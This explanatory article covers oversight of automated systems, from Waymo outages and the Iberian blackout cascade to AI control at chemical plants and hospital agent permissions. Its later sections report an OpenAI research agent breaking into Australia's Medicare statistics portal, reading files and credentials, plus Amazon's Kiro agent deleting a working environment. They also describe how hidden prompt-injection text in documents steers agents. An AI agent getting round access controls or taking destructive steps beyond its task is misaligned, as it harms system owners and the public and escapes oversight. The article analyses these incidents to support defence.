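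California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules in April. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, Automotive Fleet reports. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

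The order to leave an area addresses a weakness seen on December 20, when a Waymo car blocked the road even though the city had sent companies two messages to avoid the Grant Avenue fire. But neither a faster order nor a phone call answered in 30 seconds can move a car that is boxed in. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size or location when public safety requires it, and companies must report immobilised vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had initially refused to disclose its number of stops.

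### Fireworks and floods

Three days after the emergency rules took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic from San Francisco's July 4 fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. An instruction about dark traffic signals was no use because the same traffic jam stopped them all and outlasted some of their batteries.

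Heavy rain caused another failure on November 18. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service at about 11 am after cars had stopped in flooded streets and blocked intersections. The company had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. After a software update, another did the same in Atlanta. The day before the San Francisco floods, the DMV had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after what Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) calls a series of safety incidents.

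None of these events was a large power cut, so the new way of handling dark signals doesn't seem to have been properly tested yet. Waymo did get better at deciding when to pause service. On November 23, with another storm forecast, it paused rides in the Bay Area in advance, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Parking the fleet before a storm keeps it out of the way of ambulances, but Waymo can't do this before emergencies that nobody can forecast, such as earthquakes.

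## Automatic protection and the Iberian blackout

The devices that protect a power grid have to act before anyone could advise them, unlike a driverless taxi at a dark traffic light, which can wait for advice. They don't need AI to do this. On April 28, 2025, such devices disconnected power plants across Spain, and in less than 90 seconds the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

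### Why equipment disconnects itself

A protective relay measures voltage, current or frequency and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. Excessive voltage can break down a transformer's insulation, and a short circuit can overheat a line. European grids run at 50 cycles a second, and the frequency falls when customers draw more power than the plants supply. Running a turbine too far from its normal speed can damage its blades.

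Replacing a large transformer can take months, so it is usually better to disconnect one for an hour than to let it burn out. The relay detects a reading beyond its set limit and trips the breaker in a fraction of a second. People supervise it mainly in advance, by choosing the limit and how long a reading must stay beyond it before the breaker opens.

The Iberian blackout was a voltage problem, and voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment raises the voltage around it when it supplies reactive power and lowers the voltage when it absorbs it. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little electricity, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid.

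Most Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it halved its output, it would absorb only 10 units, and if it disconnected, it would absorb none. Either change would raise the voltage, even if it was already too high.

### Ninety seconds

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first of its kind and the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years.

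In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage twice swung up and down for a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France calmed these oscillations by connecting more lines, reducing Spain's exports to France and fixing the flow on a direct-current link between the two countries. These measures also raised the voltage, partly because the lines now carried less power.

The table combines Power Magazine's account of the panel's final report with ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), which presents the panel's earlier findings.

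| Time (pm) | Event | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Small wind and solar units cut back or disconnect, and local grids draw more power | About 525 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
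| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | – |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | – |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | – |

Without the first row, the losses come to about 2,500 MW, a tenth of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost in the blackout, according to Digital Substation. Besides supplying power, the plants had been holding the voltage down. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and some of those then reached their own limits.

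The exact chain of events is less certain than the table suggests. Modern Power Systems reports that when the panel issued its first report, it didn't know why most of the plants in the last group had disconnected. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that some owners still had no fault recordings to provide. Many clocks were also too poorly synchronised to show exactly what happened first.

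### What the operators could do

Operators can lower the voltage by disconnecting lines, adjusting transformers or connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain they did all of this by hand. At 12:32 they had only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). They had disconnected some reactors a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage, and had no time to reconnect them. The Badajoz disconnection came nineteen seconds after the one in Granada, and three seconds later Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

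Unlike Waymo's remote workers, who had too many cars to help, the Spanish operators had too little time to act, and extra staff wouldn't have given them more. Even the official scale for grid incidents is designed for slower events. The voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the extract in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

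The grid's automatic defences worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. When the frequency falls, they disconnect some customers to bring demand back into line with supply. This is the right response to a power shortage, but it leaves lightly loaded lines carrying even less power, which tends to raise the voltage. Meanwhile, the direct-current link kept exporting power from the failing grid because operators had fixed its flow to calm the oscillations. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised either.

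People then had to restart the grid. Several attempts to restore regions from their own power plants failed, and some local network companies and generators lost voice communications. Spain's transmission grid was fully back at about 4 am.

### Causes and blame

The panel drew a tree of interacting factors, none of which would have caused the collapse alone, and did not rank them. It also assigned no liability, so the last column of this table shows only who could have changed each factor.

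| Weakness | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed | Regulator and grid operator |
| Several large conventional plants gave less voltage support than the rules required | Plant owners |
| Operators switched shunt reactors by hand | Grid operator |
| Spain let the voltage rise to a level at which some plants could disconnect | Regulator |
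| Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed | Plant owners |
| Nobody could see or control most rooftop solar panels | Regulators, manufacturers and local network companies |

Red Eléctrica (2026), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, says the panel's report shows that the company did not fail. It blames the oscillations, at least nine incorrect disconnections and the conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power. It also cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout doesn't happen if those plants absorb more.

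The simulations are strong evidence against the plants, but they don't show that Red Eléctrica was blameless. Enough extra absorption from idle reactors in the right places might also have prevented the collapse. Red Eléctrica could have followed every rule and still relied on a method that was too slow.

The Spanish government's June 2025 report ruled out a cyberattack. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* lists the report's three main factors as oscillations, apparently improper disconnections and insufficient capacity to control voltage. The government and Red Eléctrica agree about the disconnections but emphasise different things about capacity. If there was too little capacity, the choice of plants to run that day matters. A plant in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided after security checks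 that no replacement was needed during the day. The company replies that the panel did not name its scheduling as a cause.

The generators have a partial defence too. The rules didn't specify how quickly conventional plants had to respond to voltage changes, and they let a plant miss its reactive power target a quarter of the time, though several plants missed it more often than that. The wind and solar farms have a better defence, because they were following the rules. The American electricity research institute EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had for years required them to be able to control voltage but had not used that capability.

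This also bears on the political argument over whether Spain relies too much on renewable energy. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). He is right that solar farms can help control voltage, but a grid that adds them without using that ability becomes harder to keep stable.

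### Did each device protect itself correctly?

Some protective devices worked as required during the blackout, but others disconnected plants too early. Spanish plants had to stay connected until the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid reached 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The panel found that some were set to disconnect at lower voltages, and that some disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. The Granada transformer disconnected when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kV. Near Badajoz the last reading was 434 kV, though the voltage may have risen further before the plants there disconnected.

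A simplified example shows how wrong and correct settings can combine. Suppose the grid is at 425 kV and five plants each hold the voltage down by 5 kV while they run. The rules require plants A, B and C to stay connected until the voltage reaches 435 kV, and D and E until it reaches 440 kV.

| Voltage before (invented numbers) | Plant that disconnects | Its limit | Within the rules? | Voltage afterwards |
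|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425 kV | A | 425 kV | No | 430 kV |
| 430 kV | B | 430 kV | No | 435 kV |
| 435 kV | C | 435 kV | Yes | 440 kV |
| 440 kV | D and E | 440 kV | Yes | 450 kV |

The cascade starts with A and B, which are badly set, and then disconnects C, D and E, even though their settings are correct. Correct limits at A and B would make a cascade less likely but would not rule it out. No plant would disconnect at 425 kV, but if some other fault pushed the voltage to 435 kV, A, B and C would all disconnect, the voltage would jump to 450 kV, and D and E would disconnect too. Spain's real margin was thin because the grid could run at up to 435 kV for short periods, while the usual European maximum is 420 kV.

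A limit that is correct for a plant's owner can be wrong for the grid. A low limit protects the owner well, because disconnecting early loses only a little output, while a burnt-out transformer costs a great deal. But the owner doesn't pay for the blackout that an early disconnection may help to cause, so someone has to check that owners follow the grid's rules.

Red Eléctrica points out that operators plan for the loss of any single element, such as one plant or line, and that this time the grid lost at least nine. This was a common-cause failure, because high voltage reached many plants at once and each disconnection raised the voltage further. If nine plants each had a 1% chance of failing in a given minute, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of losing all nine in that minute would be one in a billion billion.

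This kind of failure may be less rare than Red Eléctrica's word "unprecedented" suggests. Power Magazine reports that the ENTSO-E panel found very similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E panel blamed high voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia.

The panel's recommendations, which are all voluntary, would automate more of the emergency response and give people more preventive work. Reactors should switch automatically, and wind and solar farms should respond to voltage. Spain should keep to the 420 kV maximum. Grid operators should verify every plant's protection settings and investigate each unexpected disconnection, even when it does no harm. The last proposal may be the most useful for supervision, because a wrongly set relay can go unnoticed for years until the grid comes under strain.

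### Rules for AI in operational technology

A relay follows a simple rule that an engineer can read and test. An AI model that controls equipment may be much harder to check, and it can become less accurate as the plant changes. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance covers human oversight, the separation of networks and safe failure.

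The agencies tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. They also say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because such models can invent plausible but false information.

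To keep the AI separate from the plant's network, they prefer designs in which the network sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back into the network. Someone who took over the AI would then have no direct route to the pumps or breakers.

To prepare for failures, they want operators to be able to bypass the AI and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Staff should also plan for the new ways an AI system can fail.

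This is sensible advice for an AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. It is harder to apply to one that controls a process, because a controller has to send commands back into the plant, which rules out one-way data flow. Safety then depends on how few commands the AI can send. Nobody could have approved each disconnection on April 28, so requiring human approval for the fastest functions also amounts to keeping AI out of them. That seems right for now, at least where a simple relay already works.

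Conventional automation is not always a safe fallback either. In the Iberian blackout, automatic protection disconnected power plants in Spain. Operators who plan to rely on such automation need to know how it behaves when many devices act together.

### An AI that sets two valves

Some companies already let AI control equipment directly. The best-documented example is a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, where an AI from the automation company Yokogawa runs part of a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling them. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. The AI is now allowed to set those valves without human approval.

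It learned by trial and error on a simulator that the team had built from plant data, so its early mistakes harmed nothing. The companies then gave it more control in stages. Electronics Era reports that in early 2022 it ran the column for 35 days without a break. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Requiring operators to approve each round would have left them much of the work the AI was meant to save.

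Thirty-five winter days are a narrow test of a process that depends on the weather, but the full trial lasted almost a year. Yokogawa and ENEOS, which both had an interest in the system's success, then adopted it permanently and described it as the first of its kind in the world (Yokogawa, 2023).

This is a closed loop, like an insulin pump, and it goes further than the agencies recommend because no human approves each action. Its narrow permissions and slow pace make the lack of approval easier to defend. A grid operator had 19 seconds to react in the Iberian blackout, but an operator who checks the column every 15 minutes has a fair chance of noticing a drifting level.

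Yokogawa has since used several AI agents together to control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports early savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that they could use its safety functions. This arrangement is good as long as those functions can overrule the agents and the agents cannot change them. Using several agents also raises the problem seen in the Iberian blackout, because each can be reliable alone and still react badly to what the others do.

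### Attacks on infrastructure

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, as Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The agency did not name the victims or the hackers. According to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, the hackers automated several stages of their intrusions, with limited human involvement.

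Five days earlier, CISA said it had responded to numerous such incidents, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) explains that the tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but don't change their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. Familiar defences such as installing updates promptly, using strong logins and keeping permissions to a minimum therefore still matter, but organisations have less time to put them in place.

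Infrastructure companies also have ordinary office networks, so a breach at a power company doesn't mean the attackers reached its breakers. But much less skilled attackers have sometimes reached control equipment. The Virginia Department of Health's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises a US government alert about groups that reached control devices in water, food and energy systems and in some cases caused physical damage. According to the alert, poorly secured internet connections were to blame. Removing those connections would help against attackers whether or not they use AI.

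Like the grid operators in Spain, defenders against cyberattacks struggle to respond quickly enough. The security researcher Florian Roth says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that "an alert can arrive in seconds", but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. According to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically while keeping human approval for payments.

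The division makes sense because the response to an intrusion can't wait for a person, as a payment usually can. But software that cuts off a suspicious computer works like a protective relay. If its limit is too low, a false alarm could disconnect a healthy machine that a hospital or waterworks depends on, and if many organisations use the same software, they could all lose machines at once. Organisations would need to test those limits before an attack, just as the panel wants grid operators to verify the settings on every power plant.

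## An OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The hackers in the FBI's warning used AI to break into organisations they had decided to attack. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website even though nobody had told it to attack anything. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked the agent a harmless question about spending on medicines, and the agent got around the site's restrictions while looking for the answer. OpenAI didn't notice for about eight weeks, then took another four weeks to tell the government.

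The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. It is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

### The research question and the break-in

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI didn't intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's account, says that OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions on many subjects. One question was about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was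 supposed to answer it from published statistics.

The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 am on June 19, Canberra time. It was still June 18 in the United States, so some accounts give the earlier date. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent turned to the Medicare portal after trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

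The portal refused some of the agent's requests. According to an email that OpenAI later sent to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the agent then found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It used this weakness to read parts of program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file, which it then read back. The test file did no known harm, but it showed that an outsider could write to the server as well as read from it.

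Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. His description suggests that a person with ordinary skills could have used the same weakness. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a legacy system. The responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

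### What the agent reached

OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the government agrees. The best reason to believe them is that, according to officials, the portal holds only totals, not patient records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information but also reports that the agents saw no individual medical records.

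OpenAI has given different accounts of whether the agent also took credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its email of September 10, it said there was no evidence that the model had accessed any. But in its public account, published 18 days later, it said the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online and Anews. OpenAI may have learned more in between. The difference matters because stolen credentials can be used to get into other systems, and Services Australia had less reason to replace them urgently while it was relying on the email.

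The government and OpenAI also gave conflicting accounts of what the agents did on other websites. When the government disclosed the break-in, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contact with three other agencies appeared to have been "entirely normal". A few days later, OpenAI said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at the Victorian Department of Health, and that it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible. It also said a crime statistics tool in New South Wales had returned configuration details and logs, and that agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

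Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI decided the last of these cases did not meet its threshold for disclosure, because the activity seemed consistent with public access. That reasonably describes the data the agents obtained, but a website's owner would still want to know about a failed attempt to get past the site's controls.

### Ninety-seven days

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing for similar cases and found the Medicare break-in. Its security team had documented it by August 12. The table uses Canberra dates.

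| Period in 2026 | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the break-in |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not notified Services Australia |
| September 10 to 11 | 1 | OpenAI's email sat in a mailbox for tip-offs from the public |
| September 11 to 15 | 4 | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and told the national cyber security agency |
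| September 15 to 19 | 4 | The news reached the prime minister's office |
| September 19 to 24 | 5 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI, then told the public |

OpenAI told the inquiry that it waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. This is a weak excuse, as Kwon largely conceded. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the flaw while the investigation continued, but the flaw stayed open for another month to anyone who found it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government.

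Part of the explanation may be OpenAI's approach to misalignment, in which an AI system does things its developers or users did not intend. The company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question to discuss in publications, according to SiliconANGLE. The owner of an insecure server needs to know at once and cannot wait for a finished research paper.

The government acted more quickly once it had the email, but it had not detected the break-in itself. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's message. Marles later said the government's own review made clear that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections". That is hard to reconcile with an intrusion the government did not detect in 12 weeks, and it has not published the findings that might explain why.

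### Would anyone notice next time?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged a team for urgent review. This is plausible, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 to suspicious activity by agents in the Hugging Face case, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Annie's reviewer failed similarly, noticing the invented diagnosis but saving it anyway.

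Sampling is unlikely to help much, because serious cases are so rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, according to the Information Age timeline, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. If there were two billion runs and 100 of them each affected one organisation, that would be one run in 20 million. A random 1% sample would contain 20 million runs and about one such case. The true rate could be much higher, since several runs may have affected the same organisation and the review was still going on.

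A company therefore has to search every run automatically for suspicious actions. OpenAI has been searching past runs, using AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A live monitor would have to detect the same behaviour within minutes to help the website's owner much.

In Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor what their agents do. Sharma works for a security company, but a hospital would be unwise to assume it can watch its agents more closely than OpenAI did.

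### A good answer by the wrong route

Unlike a faulty device, the Medicare agent could have completed its task correctly and still caused harm. A blood test would expose a faulty Libre 3 sensor. The agent's task was to find a number, and even if it had returned the right one, it would still have broken into a government server to look for it. An evaluator who checked only the final answer might have given the agent full marks.

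Finding this kind of failure requires examining the agent's steps. IDx-DR can give only a few results, but an agent with live internet access can send almost any request to almost any website. Tests can show that the agent usually behaves well, but they can't cover every site it may later visit.

Nobody at Services Australia had authorised the agent to read the portal's internal files, but the server's weak security made this technically possible. In that technical sense, an agent's permissions include whatever it can reach through weaknesses in other people's websites, and an AI company can't know all of those weaknesses in advance. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible but leaves them paying to defend themselves against agents they never asked for.

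The case also involves both safety and security. It was an accident for OpenAI, with no hostile intent, but an intrusion for Services Australia, which had to respond much as it would to a human hacker. The agency couldn't have used a record of the agent's stated purpose to determine whether another intruder had exploited the same vulnerability.

According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic revealed in July that its own agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised activity involving Australian government systems and found none.

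OpenAI's most useful change was to block live internet access in the research environments where the agent had been running. Models there now see stored copies of web pages. A stored copy can't carry out an instruction, so a misbehaving agent can do much less damage. Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, says that a system shouldn't be responsible for containing itself, and this protection meets that standard because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But many useful agents can't work this way, such as one that books appointments and has to connect to a live calendar.

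### The government's response

Albanese announced an urgent review and a forensic investigation when he disclosed the break-in on September 24. The investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon repeated the apology in person at the parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and was checking its tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

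On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and create an AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties. Companies would have to report incidents, maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models. Reporting is currently voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty.

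Such a duty would shorten only part of the delay. If the law had required companies to report an incident within three days of discovering it, the 29 days in the Medicare case would have been cut to three, but the 54 days before discovery would have been the same. A deadline that starts at discovery could even give companies a reason not to look very hard for incidents. The planned duties to maintain controls and accept outside evaluation are meant to cover that gap, and the regulator will need to enforce them as strictly as the deadline.

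The review also recommends considering protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such protections would encourage companies to report cases like the failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare, which OpenAI faced no consequences for keeping quiet.

It is still unsettled whether OpenAI broke the law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken it. HeadTopics says the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police didn't open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the intrusion was lawful.

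One option under consideration is a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that it would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors could focus on the company's precautions. OpenAI blocked live internet access within about three months of the break-in, which suggests it could have done so earlier. A court would still have to decide whether leaving the access open was unreasonable at the time.

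As described, the offence would apply to companies that develop AI models. But many future failures may begin when a customer gives an ordinary agent too much access, as seems to have happened at Amazon.

### Amazon's coding agent

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, caused the interruption. Engineers had let Kiro make changes to the system, the newspaper said, and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

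Amazon denied that AI was to blame. It said the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured permissions, and that any other tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that the interruption affected a single service in one region.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because the Financial Times describes what the agent did and Amazon explains why it was able to do it. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, whether a person or an agent was using them. But overly broad permissions can go unnoticed for years if the people who hold them would never think of deleting a working system to fix a small problem, while an agent may try it on the first day.

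| | Medicare portal | Amazon cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find a spending figure | Make changes to a system |
| Authorised access | Public pages only | Internal access, broader than intended |
| Harmful step | Getting around restrictions and reading internal files | Deleting and recreating the environment, according to the Financial Times |
| What could have stopped it | No live internet access, or a secure portal | Narrower permissions, or a second person's approval |

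Hospitals are more likely to repeat Amazon's mistake than OpenAI's, because an agent that works with patient records needs authorised access to them.

### Permissions in a hospital

Hospitals are starting to use agents to read records, book appointments, prepare bills and draft orders for drugs and tests. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, warns that badly designed AI systems can give attackers new ways in if they have excessive access, take untrusted inputs or act automatically without adequate safeguards. Its guidance is for organisations that use AI in cyber defence, but a hospital agent can have all three weaknesses.

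The table shows how much the danger varies between four ordinary jobs.

| Job | Permission it needs | What could go wrong | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a record before a visit | Read one patient's record | Private information leaks | No |
| Book appointments | Read and change the calendar | A patient loses a slot for an urgent scan | Only if someone notices in time |
| Prepare bills | Read treatment codes and create claims | The hospital claims for treatment it didn't give | Usually, at some cost |
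| Draft orders | Read the record and save a draft | A doctor signs an order for the wrong dose | Yes, until the patient receives the drug |

Giving an agent a separate account with narrow permissions for each of its four jobs limits the damage if something goes wrong with one of them. With a single account for all four, a booking mistake could spread to drug orders, and an intruder who took over the agent would get access to everything at once. Separate accounts are more work to set up and maintain.

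The harm from a break-in also depends on how many records the agent can access. Suppose a hospital holds 500,000 patient records and an agent prepares summaries for the 200 patients coming in tomorrow. The agent needs only those 200 records tonight. If it can access only those, a break-in that night exposes 0.04% of the hospital's patients, but if it can access the whole database, the break-in could expose all of them.

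Read access is riskier than it looks because a hospital can't take back private information once it has leaked. An agent that can read records and also send messages or open web pages can leak what it reads, even if it can't change any records. A hospital can often remove this danger by taking away one of those abilities.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as text, and they don't reliably tell the two apart, so a model may treat a sentence in a document as a command. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to get the agent to read a document.

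A hospital has to accept documents from outside, such as referral letters, patient messages, insurance forms and records from other clinics, and any of them could contain text that a busy reader wouldn't notice. If an agent can only summarize these documents, the worst result is probably a false or misleading summary. If it can also cancel appointments or send records elsewhere, the same text can do far more harm. That is why the fixed drug list in Utah matters more than whether outside testers could make Doctronic's chatbot give bad advice.

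Being hard to fool most of the time isn't enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each document has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then with n documents:

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose an agent follows a hidden instruction 1% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 documents containing such instructions has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and with 300 documents the chance is about 95%. A hospital might accept an agent that misread one referral letter in 100 if staff checked the results, but the same failure rate offers very little protection against a persistent attacker. Real attackers may do even better, because they can change the wording after each failure.

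One defence is to separate reading from acting. A program with no other permissions reads the letter and fills in fixed fields, such as the patient's name, the department and a date. A second program books the appointment from those fields and never receives the letter. A command hidden in the letter can't reach the second program through the date field, for example, because that field accepts only a date. This limits what an attacker can do, but the letter can still contain a false date or the wrong department.

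### Agents that nobody approved

A hospital can only restrict the agents it knows about. Suppose a doctor who is behind on paperwork installs an agent on a laptop and logs it in with their own password. The agent can read and change whatever the doctor can, which in many hospitals is a lot. Everything it does appears in the hospital's records under the doctor's name, so an investigator can't easily separate the agent's actions from the doctor's.

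Nobody will have tested the agent on the hospital's systems or checked where it sends data. If the maker later finds a fault, it may not know that the hospital uses the agent, let alone whom to contact. Even though OpenAI knew which agency's server its agent had entered, its warning went unread for almost 36 hours.

Staff who install such tools usually have a real problem with their workload, so an approved agent with narrow permissions would probably do more than a ban to keep unapproved ones out, especially if the hospital also blocks unknown software from logging in to patient records.

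### Which safeguards would have worked

The FDA is still asking questions about agents in medicine, and published measurements of how often hospital agents exceed their permissions or follow instructions hidden in documents are hard to find. So are trials of safeguards in hospitals, and the case for most safeguards is therefore based on reasoning and on incidents outside hospitals.

Narrow permissions have the strongest case because they would have prevented the harm in both incidents. The agent at OpenAI couldn't have entered the portal without live internet access, and Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment if its account had lacked permission to do so. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio assumes that agents will sometimes cross boundaries, and he told ITPro that the priority is to keep those that do from reaching sensitive material or stopping essential services. His company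 sells products for this purpose, but the advice is sound, and a hospital can follow much of it with the access controls it already has.

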